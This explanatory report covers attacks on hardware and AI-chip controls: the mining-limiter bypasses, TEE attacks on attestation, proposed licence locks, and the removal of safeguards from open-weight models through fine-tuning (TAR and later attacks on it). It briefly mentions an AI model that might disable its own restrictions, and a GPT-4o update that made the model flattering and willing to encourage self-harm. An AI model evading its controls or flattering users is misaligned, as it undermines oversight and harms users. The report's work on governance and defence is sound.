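Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* relays another explanation for the console's long survival, from the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer. Since 2016, Microsoft had offered a developer mode that let owners install their own apps, including emulators, which run games made for older consoles. Many people break into consoles to do this, so they had little reason to attack the Xbox One. Commenters on Hacker News add that most of its games were also available for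 PCs, often in better versions.

Developer mode cannot explain the first two years, because it did not exist yet. It also did nothing for people who wanted to play pirated games, the attackers Chen was most worried about. According to Windows Report, Gaasedelen said that researchers had tried and failed. One forum commenter says that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and "were just outgunned". An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the 2026 break took enough effort to make it believable.

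Sources disagree about whether the PlayStation 4, which Sony launched the same month, was cracked in its first few years. Kotaku says people considered it jailbroken by 2016, but Chen was still calling it uncracked in 2019. He may have meant that no break worked on up-to-date consoles. Even if Kotaku is right, the PlayStation 4 sold twice as many units, so its attackers' larger audience, and not only its different lock, could explain the earlier break.

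The PlayStation 3's history also hints that motive matters. Sony at first let owners install the Linux operating system on the console. A Hacker News commenter argues that this delayed a successful attack on the console in two ways. It gave hobbyists much of what they wanted, and it led attackers to spend years on the very strong barrier between Linux and the rest of the machine. The games system had a flaw that was much easier to exploit, through the USB port. Sony later withdrew Linux support.

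Motive and engineering can be combined in a rough calculation. If a break takes *W* years of expert work and the equivalent of *P* full-time experts are working on it, the lock lasts about

*W* / *P*

years. A lock that takes six years of expert work lasts twelve years if one person works on it half-time, but three months if 24 people work full-time and can divide up the task. The same lock can therefore look excellent on an unpopular console and poor on a valuable one.

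The Xbox One probably had a large *W* and a small *P*. Its engineering was the main reason it lasted, since the first hardware break was extremely laborious even though it targeted the oldest and weakest model. But twelve years is too optimistic a forecast for a similar lock on an AI chip. A government that cannot buy enough chips could assign a large team to breaking the lock, and a developer mode that allowed emulators would not reduce its motivation. Such a mode could still help with ordinary customers, who have less reason to look for a break in a lock that lets them do most of what they want.

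### A mining limit that Nvidia undid itself

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. Miners earn money by running a calculation, called hashing, as many times a second as possible. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced on 18 February that the driver for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hashing speed by about half. Nvidia later called cards with this limit Lite Hash Rate models, and offered miners a separate product without display outputs.

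Nvidia told PC Gamer, in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that users could not remove the mining limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The card went on sale on 25 February.

In March, Nvidia posted a test version of its driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said the driver had accidentally included code for internal development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already on other websites. The handshake offered no protection because the faulty driver was a genuine Nvidia product.

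Some secondary checks still worked. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, the driver looked for signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor attached. Nvidia then changed the RTX 3060 cards it shipped from mid-May to reject the old driver. Smith guessed that it had burned fuses in the new chips, as console makers do. Cards that customers already owned could still use the leaked driver.

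Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of its faster cards, and this time miners had to work out for themselves how to bypass it. Their software reached about 70 percent of full speed in August 2021. Some miners also got full use of a card by mining two currencies at once, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. On 8 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a program that restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). Nvidia had put a third version of the limit in two models launched that year. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon got those to 90 percent of full speed.

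Unlocking a single RTX 3060 was worth no more than unlocking an Xbox. Doubling the card's mining speed was worth roughly as much as a second limited card, which had a list price of $329, compared with Chen's figure of $600 for ten Xbox games. But a miner might own hundreds of cards, and NiceHash could develop one program and distribute it to all its users. After that, unlocking another card cost almost nothing. The main remaining risk was downloading malware that promised to remove the limit.

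The two locks also had different jobs. An Xbox One in its normal mode runs only programs that Microsoft has signed. A graphics card has to run whatever its owner writes, so Nvidia's limiter had to detect one forbidden calculation among everything else the card might run. Miners could defeat it by making their work look different or by exploiting the gap between the forbidden calculation and the permitted ones. AI chips also run their customers' own programs, so a control designed to detect forbidden training would face the same difficulty, while one that only checks for a valid licence would not.

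The limiter may still have helped. Nvidia wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners during a shortage, and a year of reduced mining speed could have deterred some of them. By the time NiceHash had unlocked most of the cards, mining was becoming less profitable and cards were easier to find. But nobody has shown how many cards went to gamers because of the limiter.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining, which left Nvidia's mining limiter with nothing to prevent, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* explains. Within a month, users noticed that Nvidia's newest drivers no longer contained the limiter. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reports that Nvidia did not list the removal in its release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter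 for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) suggests that the company was trying to clear unsold stock.

### Repair and repetition

A flaw in a chip's most basic code can be much worse when the attack is easy to repeat, as it was on the Nintendo Switch. *The Power of Physical Access* (Trent, 2019) describes hackers gaining extensive control of the console less than two years after its launch. A commenter on Hacker News attributes this to a programming error in a recovery mode of its Nvidia chip. An owner could exploit the error with a simple physical connection and a prepared memory card, instead of thousands of precisely timed power cuts. The commenter adds that Nvidia's newer chips no longer have this mode and that several processors check one another in their recovery system.

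| Device | Time to break | Cause | Reach of one break | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 mining limit, first version | Under a month | Nvidia released a driver that removed it | Existing cards in some configurations, by download | Only in newly made cards |
| Mining limit, second version | About 3 months to 70% of full speed; a year to 100% | Mining software got round the limit | Nearly all cards of that version, by download | A revised limit in new models, which miners soon mostly undid |
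| Nintendo Switch | Under 2 years | Programming error in the chip's recovery mode | Consoles with the flawed chip; simple to repeat | Newer chips without that mode |
| PlayStation 3 | Several years | Flaw in the games system, reached through USB | Consoles with the flawed software | Software update |
| Xbox One, apps only | Over 10 years | Software flaw | Consoles with certain system versions; no piracy | Software update, within about a month |
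| Xbox One, boot code | Over 12 years | Precisely timed power disturbances | 2013 model only; each console needs soldering | None for existing consoles; later models had more protection |

These times run from each product's launch, because nobody recorded when serious attempts began. They therefore reflect both how strong the lock was and how much people wanted to break it. The other columns are easier to compare. The mining limit failed quickly on a large scale because one program worked on most cards. The Xbox One did better partly because Microsoft could fix the parts attackers reached first, and the one part it couldn't fix was small, heavily protected and expensive to attack on every console.

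### Whether AI shortens these times

AI agents are well suited to the related task of rebuilding the source code of a finished program, such as a video game. Programmers write source code as readable text, and a computer translates it into the machine instructions that customers receive.

An agent can write source code, compile it into machine code and compare the result with the original game's. If they differ, it can try again without a person checking its progress.

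The same skill should help people attack software locks. Every owner of a graphics card with a mining limit had a copy of Nvidia's driver, and an agent that could turn it into readable code would probably have shortened the year that miners needed to get around the limit. But understanding a well-designed lock is not enough to open it. For example, someone with the complete source code of a signature check still lacks the private key needed to produce a valid signature.

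An agent has much less to work with when attacking silicon. Attackers could not read the Xbox One's boot code before breaking in, so they had no original to compare their guesses with. They also had to run each experiment on a real console. If a restart takes five seconds, a million restarts take 58 days on one machine, no matter how well the software chooses the timings. With 20 consoles, an attacker could finish in three days, so adding consoles may help as much as using a smarter agent.

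AI could still reduce the number of experiments. It could write the software that runs them, look for patterns in the power measurements and suggest which timings to try next. If it cut a million restarts to 100,000, the 58 days would fall to about six. This would mostly reduce the work of finding a break, and the next owner would still have to solder equipment to their own console.

Locks that have survived because few experts cared about them are in more danger. AI agents could do some of the work that attackers have lacked the skilled people to do. This would raise *P* in the earlier calculation even if attackers recruited no one, so an obscure device could attract as much effort as a popular one.

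Manufacturers can use the same tools to look for flaws, and can fix software flaws long after selling the device. They cannot update permanent boot code, so they have to find its flaws before production, while an attacker can return to it ten years later with better tools. This strengthens the case for Microsoft's approach of keeping the permanent code small and making everything above it replaceable.

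## Can an AI chip resist someone with physical access?

Microsoft designed the Xbox One's processor assuming that the console's owner would attack it. The processors in AI data centres are well protected against hostile software but much less so against someone who opens the server. That may suit a cloud company that guards its own building, but a smuggler or a hostile state controls the building as well as the chips.

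Many data-centre processors include a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. A hospital could then analyse patient records on a rented computer without letting the cloud company read them. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The processor can also sign an attestation that it ran the customer's code.

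Controls on AI chips could use the same features. A regulator might accept a signed report that a training run stayed below a legal limit, and a location check needs a signing key that the holder cannot extract. Both depend on the TEE withstanding attacks by the people who run the machine.

### What under $1,000 of equipment could do

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors.

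| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under €50 | DDR4 | Exposed protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Up to about $1,000 | DDR4 | Exposed Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Exposed Intel attestation keys and undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation |

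The cost figures come from KU Leuven, Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and the security news site The Hacker News. All three attacks require access to the server's main circuit board. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which a machine's operator already has. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to a news report that Schneier quotes.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that a program is running inside a TEE. According to The Hacker News, the researchers also showed an attacker could run AI work without the protection Nvidia's chips are supposed to provide.

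The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so breaking that processor's TEE also breaks the GPU's attestation. The attackers therefore did not need to extract a key from the Nvidia chip. A control inside an AI chip can fail because of a weakness in the server's main processor.

These attacks cost little per chip. Suppose a holder has 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, and each server takes an hour to prepare and attack. Ten technicians could finish in 125 hours, or about three working weeks, and could reuse their equipment on each server. If the issuer accepted a report signed by any genuine processor, one extracted key might be enough for all the servers.

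KU Leuven says that an attacker with access to the circuit board can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. This is a problem for the tamper-evident standard that Ansari proposes for states, because an inspector who arrived later would find nothing wrong. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, though an attack that leaves no trace could easily go unnoticed.

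### Outside the threat model

Intel (2025) said the first two attacks were outside the scope of what its memory encryption protects against, and cited a 2021 paper in which it had described that limit. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position. AMD also told customers that physical attacks were out of scope and that it had no plans to fix them.

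Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel had disclosed the limit, but Schneier has the better argument about what customers expect, because a main reason to use a TEE is to avoid trusting the cloud company, whose staff can open the servers.

It hardly matters who is right for a control aimed at the chip's own holder, because a chipmaker that excludes physical attacks from those it defends against does not offer the protection such a control needs. In a technical paper revised in April 2026, Intel (2026) rates how well its processors protect data in memory.

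| Threat | Protection against software | Protection against physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | Yes | Partial |
| Altering the data | Yes | None in the basic mode, partial in the stronger one |
| Replacing the data with an old copy | Yes | None |

The last row matters for licences. If a chip kept its remaining allowance in ordinary memory, a holder who could restore an old copy of that memory could get back allowance the chip had already used. The designer therefore has to store the allowance inside the chip.

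KU Leuven's team had already published the BadRAM attack in 2024. Intel and AMD fixed it in software, but Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still exposed. A lasting repair requires changes to the processor's encryption circuits, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for those changes. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it affected performance.

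As a workaround, Sakurai proposes that an organisation that guards its computers sign a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. A customer then checks that the number in the attestation matches one of the certificates. The check takes about five milliseconds and stops an attacker who has broken a processor elsewhere from passing it off as one of the organisation's. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, describes a similar system that Intel is developing.

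Both systems help customers who trust a cloud company confirm that they are dealing with it. Neither system helps an issuer who distrusts the company itself, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

Even the stricter proposals rely on a secure building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require AI chips to protect a model during a physical attack on the hardware. But it would also require shielded racks and entrances that stop intruders from following staff inside, much as nuclear weapons are protected by guards as well as locks.

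### A licence in firmware

The fastest way to put a licence check on existing AI chips is through firmware signed by the manufacturer, so that a holder can't simply delete the check. In RAND's version of offline licensing, which Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A holder's 10,000 expired chips would provide about as much computing power as 100 licensed ones. That would be too little to train a leading model, but a million expired chips would match 10,000 licensed ones, which would still be useful.

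RAND also suggested adapting counters that Nvidia's H100 already uses to record its operations, and adding logic to stop the chip at a limit set by its licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined holder. Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them.

The slowdown can be less severe than 99 percent. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted features of its memory system, such as the size or speed of a shared store of recently used data. Cutting one such resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent. The added circuits were tiny, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second. An issuer could use this method to slow a chip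 gradually.

The design assumes that neither an AI model nor a human attacker can alter the chip, so it can enforce a decision but does not protect the chip from tampering. Ma and Forzani were mainly concerned with an AI model that might try to disable its own restrictions through software.

Firmware licensing also relies on checks in only a few places. The first hardware break of the Xbox One showed that a holder can sometimes make a processor skip a check by disturbing its power supply. Petrie, who had earlier designed a firmware licence, cites its vulnerability to attacks on a single point of failure as a reason for his newer proposal.

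### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block independently checks whether the chip has a valid licence.

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number as a challenge, and the chip sends it to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
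3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block performs uses up one unit of the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working.

Each block also does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right depending on its address. If the holder cuts the block out, the chip loses that function and produces wrong results. The holder would have to disable the licence check without damaging the useful circuit beside it, thousands of times on every chip.

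The issuer does not have to send a shutdown signal, which a smuggler could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it.

The random challenge prevents the holder from using an old licence again. Petrie calculates the chance that a new challenge matches a previous one, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years. The number of earlier licences is

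1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 ≈ 3.6 trillion

The paper gives 36 trillion, which would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect the conclusion, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible challenges. The chance of a match is about 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected figure and 1 in 10²⁵ with the original.

The circuits would also take up little of the chip. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would account for

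10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It can spend at most $100,000 per chip, so the blocks only have to make unlocking each chip cost more than that. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

### How much the extra locks add

A holder who had to trick many blocks at the same instant would have almost no chance. If he had a 1 percent chance of tricking each block and the attempts were independent, his chance of tricking even ten together would be 1 in 10²⁰.

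But the blocks keep their allowances separately, so the attacker might be able to trick them one at a time. At one attempt a second, each block would take an average of 100 seconds, and 10,000 blocks would take about twelve days. If a licence covered one day's work, he would need twelve days to get one day's use from one chip. That is far easier than tricking all the blocks at once, but much too slow to run a large data centre.

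Petrie suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense interference. A failed attempt that crashed the chip would help the defender even more, because every allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. The blocks could also run their checks at random times, so the holder would not know when to interfere.

Altering the circuits directly would require thousands of precise edits per chip. Petrie notes that the features on the most advanced chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve. He proposes putting the licence check beside the useful circuit, so that an editing mistake could ruin both.

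None of this helps if the holder finds a way to avoid the blocks altogether. He might, for example, rewrite his program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls, so the designers would have to check that every useful path through the chip goes through several blocks. A shared flaw in the blocks' logic would be just as serious, because the holder could use it on all of them. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different block designs on the same chip.

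Ansari thinks the 40,000-transistor budget is tight because designers would need extra circuits to detect interference and to prevent a block's power use or timing from revealing secrets. He also points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

The chip has room for larger blocks, since 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5 percent of an H100 even if each needed five times as many transistors. Some of Ansari's concern applies only to designs that contain a secret, and Petrie's main version has none. The detectors are still necessary because an attacker can trick a check even when the chip holds no secret.

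Petrie acknowledges other drawbacks. Thousands of extra blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop an honest customer's machine. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the data centre. An operator who keeps the machines off the internet for security might worry that someone could hide stolen information in that data.

### When the algorithm fails

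A permanent lock also depends on mathematics that nobody can replace after the chip is made. HAWK, a digital signature method, shows how suddenly that can become a problem. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

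Halving a key's strength cuts the time needed to break it by far more than half. If an attack on a 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, an attack on a key of half that strength takes 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers could withdraw it because nobody had deployed it. If a chipmaker had built it into a million AI chips as the only way to check a licence, the issuer would have had no comparable remedy.

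The algorithm in such a chip would have to stay secure for years. If adding the circuit to new chips takes one to four years, and customers use the chips for five, an algorithm that designers choose at the end of 2026 has to stay secure until between 2032 and 2035. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding its weakness, and AI is making it easier to search for such weaknesses.

Petrie would therefore mix blocks that use different algorithms, including some that resist quantum computers. If a chip had 10,000 blocks divided equally among four algorithms, breaking one algorithm would open 2,500 blocks, and the other 7,500 would still stop the chip. The issuer would have to produce valid licences for all four, so a mistake with any one of them would also stop an honest customer's chip.

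One type of block would use no cryptographic algorithm at all. The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in it and give the issuer a copy. Each challenge would name 50 of these bits, and a valid licence would contain their values. With about 100 licences over five years, the holder would learn at most

100 × 50 = 5,000 bits

which is half the secret. A typical new challenge would then ask for 25 bits that he did not know. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible answers. If the block allowed one guess a second, trying them all would take a little over a year.

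That estimate is too optimistic if the block issues a new challenge after each wrong guess, because the holder will sometimes be lucky and get one with far fewer unknown bits. He knows each requested bit with a chance of one half, and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time. His chance of getting all 50 right is therefore

(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one guess a second, the holder would need about three weeks on average. The designer could prevent this by storing more bits. With 20,000 bits, the holder would know only a quarter of the secret after five years, and his average time would rise to about 500 years. But unlike the public-key version, this block contains a secret that a holder could try to read directly.

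### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

A second proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts most of the protection in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor that checks what the AI chip is doing, and a tamper-proof enclosure around the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. Several AI chips could share one enclosure.

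The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can inspect data and instructions passing in either direction. It encrypts and signs what leaves the enclosure. Processors in different enclosures can then combine their records to certify, for example, that thousands of chips together used less than a certain amount of computing power to train a model.

The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It might require a licence for training runs above a certain size, or keep a finished model encrypted so that only approved chips can run it. The authorities could change these rules with signed updates, which would also deliver security fixes. The processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update at least every three months.

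If someone tries to open the enclosure, a sensor triggers the destruction of the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the reports. The chip could also permanently disable itself by blowing many microscopic fuses, much like the self-disabling mechanism in a nuclear weapon. The sensor would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

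In *Part II*, their account of the technical options, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking reports about past work, because inspectors can discover widespread tampering. A state might openly break a promise about future work, so in that case the enclosure has to disable the chip before the state can bypass the rules.

Automatic destruction also makes mistakes expensive. If the sensors wrongly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. The enclosure also has to let out the chip's heat, and repairs are difficult if opening it destroys the contents. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, and roughly estimate that the whole system could add 1 to 2 percent to costs without being a significant burden, or 5 percent if regulations required it.

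Ansari finds the enclosure easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, because designers can concentrate their defences on a single boundary. But the guarantee processor is then a single point of failure, because a holder who gets control of it without setting off the sensor can make it approve anything. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

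One reply is to combine the two designs. Petrie lists enclosures among the possible defences for his blocks. With both in place, a holder would have to open the enclosure without triggering the sensor and then defeat the blocks. The guarantee processor could inspect training runs that are too complicated for the blocks to check, and the blocks could still stop the chip if someone took over the processor.

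FlexHEG's updates would also make it easier to replace a broken algorithm. But some permanent part of the guarantee processor has to verify the first update, and if the algorithm it uses is broken, an attacker could install false updates. The lesson of HAWK therefore applies to FlexHEG's root of trust as well as to Petrie's blocks.

### Sabotage before the chip is sold

Sabotage of the chip's design is the attack by states that worries Ansari most, and neither an enclosure nor 10,000 blocks would protect against it. Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits. If the sabotage affected every chip, examining one could be enough to find it, but the examiners would have to recognise it among billions of transistors. A larger sample helps only if the saboteur altered only some of the chips.

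Random-number generators are particularly hard to check, because a weak one can produce numbers that look random. If a block began to repeat its challenges, the holder could reuse old licences. Petrie therefore suggests including some blocks that make their challenges by combining their own identity number with a counter. These blocks would permanently record each licence by changing one bit of memory, so daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits.

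Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in putting FlexHEG's guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, because a thief could not divert AI chips from the factory before the processor was attached. But outsiders may find a deeply integrated processor harder to audit.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

No complete version of either proposal exists. Ansari rates both as needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls. Some parts have reached the testing stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use from outside. At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, researchers presented a method, developed with commercially available products, for destroying a GPU in response to tampering. These tests do not show that an enclosure could detect a skilled attacker in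 time.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding FlexHEG's functions to AI chips.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Quickest to introduce | The holder can easily change or replace it |
| Firmware | Quick, and runs only with the maker's signature | Depends on whatever physical protection the chip already has |
| Part added to an existing chip | Needs less help from the chipmaker | The holder may be able to detach it |
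| Hardware built into a new chip | Best security and access to data | Slowest, and cannot protect existing chips |

They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Built-in hardware will miss that date. They estimated that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years once manufacturers began serious work. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for training leading models. The total is

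1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the earliest

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the latest

If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate based on CNAS's figures is similar, at 2032 to 2034. Neither estimate includes time for governments to agree on who would issue the licences.

Replacing one of a server's existing parts could be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects an AI chip to others. A guarantee processor on that card could control the data passing between chips, and a company other than the chipmaker might be able to build it. The designers would still need a sealed enclosure to stop the holder from putting the original card back.

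### The chips already in use

Adding locks to new chips does not disable older ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that existing chips would continue to operate for years with few or no guarantees. The forecast of 3.7 to 7.9 years covers only how long they would remain useful for training leading models, and their owners may keep them longer.

Rapid growth would at least reduce their share. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the unprotected share after *t* months would be

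2^(−*t*/10)

even if nobody retired an old chip. It would fall to 25 percent after 20 months and about 6 percent after 40. If growth slowed, the share would fall more slowly.

The unprotected chips would still have as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips had when the locks arrived. Ansari also points out that developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. The old chips may fall too far behind to train the best models of 2034, but they could probably train models better than those of 2026. An issuer who wants to prevent a particular dangerous ability, not just limit the most advanced models, would therefore have to control the old chips too.

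Firmware updates and added parts could protect some of these chips, but a smuggler with a chip that works without a licence has no reason to install them.

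## Can a safeguard in model weights survive whoever has the weights?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on any of the unprotected chips already in use, and the developer can't add a lock to that copy afterwards. The weights file has no enclosure to detect tampering, and the holder can change every number in it. He can also make as many perfect copies as he likes, so if an attack ruins one he can start again from another, whereas a thief who sets off the self-disabling mechanism in a nuclear weapon loses the weapon.

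The developer also can't recall the file. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A website can stop offering a model, but existing copies still work and people can keep sharing them.

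The same paper cites estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability, a model that anyone can download may therefore reach it within about a year.

### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

Developers use three kinds of control to stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon.

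| Control | How it works | What the holder has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | A separate program checks requests and answers | Run the model without the filter |
| Trained refusal | Training makes the model decline certain requests | Change the weights until the model complies |
| Missing knowledge | The developer removes dangerous knowledge or never teaches it | Recover the knowledge or supply it |

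Filters are useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, but they offer no protection against a holder of the weights, who can leave the filters off.

Refusal is trained into the weights, so the holder has to do some work to remove it. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples that includes refusals. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answers closer to the examples. A holder can also fine-tune the model, using examples that teach it to answer instead of refuse.

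Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps have consistently been enough to undo the best safeguards in model weights. Holders have published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled, and anyone can download them.

A model's refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Researchers have therefore tried to make refusals harder to remove, or to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

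### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known attempt at a tougher safeguard. With TAR, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it so that the safeguard still works after the attack.

1. The developer gives the model an initial safeguard, for example by scrambling its internal response to text about weapons.
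2. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps to undo the safeguard.
3. The program measures how much dangerous ability the copy has recovered.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
5. It repeats this up to 750 times, with a variety of simulated attacks.

In mathematical terms, the developer looks for weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

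*a* × average of *T*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *R*(*θ*)

The tamper-resistance term, *T*, is large if the safeguard fails after a simulated attack, and it is averaged over those attacks. The retention term, *R*, is large if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or if its internal activity on such text drifts from what it was before. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms, and for biology Tamirisa and colleagues used *a* = 4 and *b* = 1.

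Tamirisa and colleagues chose *T* to reward the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next word of a dangerous text, and the simulated attacks then failed from beginning to end. The obvious alternative, making the attacker's error as large as possible, worked less well because the model learned to cause huge errors in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right.

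| Subject | WMDP score, no defence | WMDP score, TAR before attack | WMDP score, TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same attacks, the best rival method scored 61.3 percent in biology, so TAR looked like a large improvement. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9 percent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

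The 2024 abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The longest test ran for 5,000 steps, but the default was 500. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract of the version they published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Repeating the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original biology attacks on TAR. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time, which the original tests had not done. Some runs failed, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but the best run of each attack brought the WMDP score above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's. Zhang's master's-level study at MIT, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant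 Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also found that the same attack could succeed from one starting point and fail from another.

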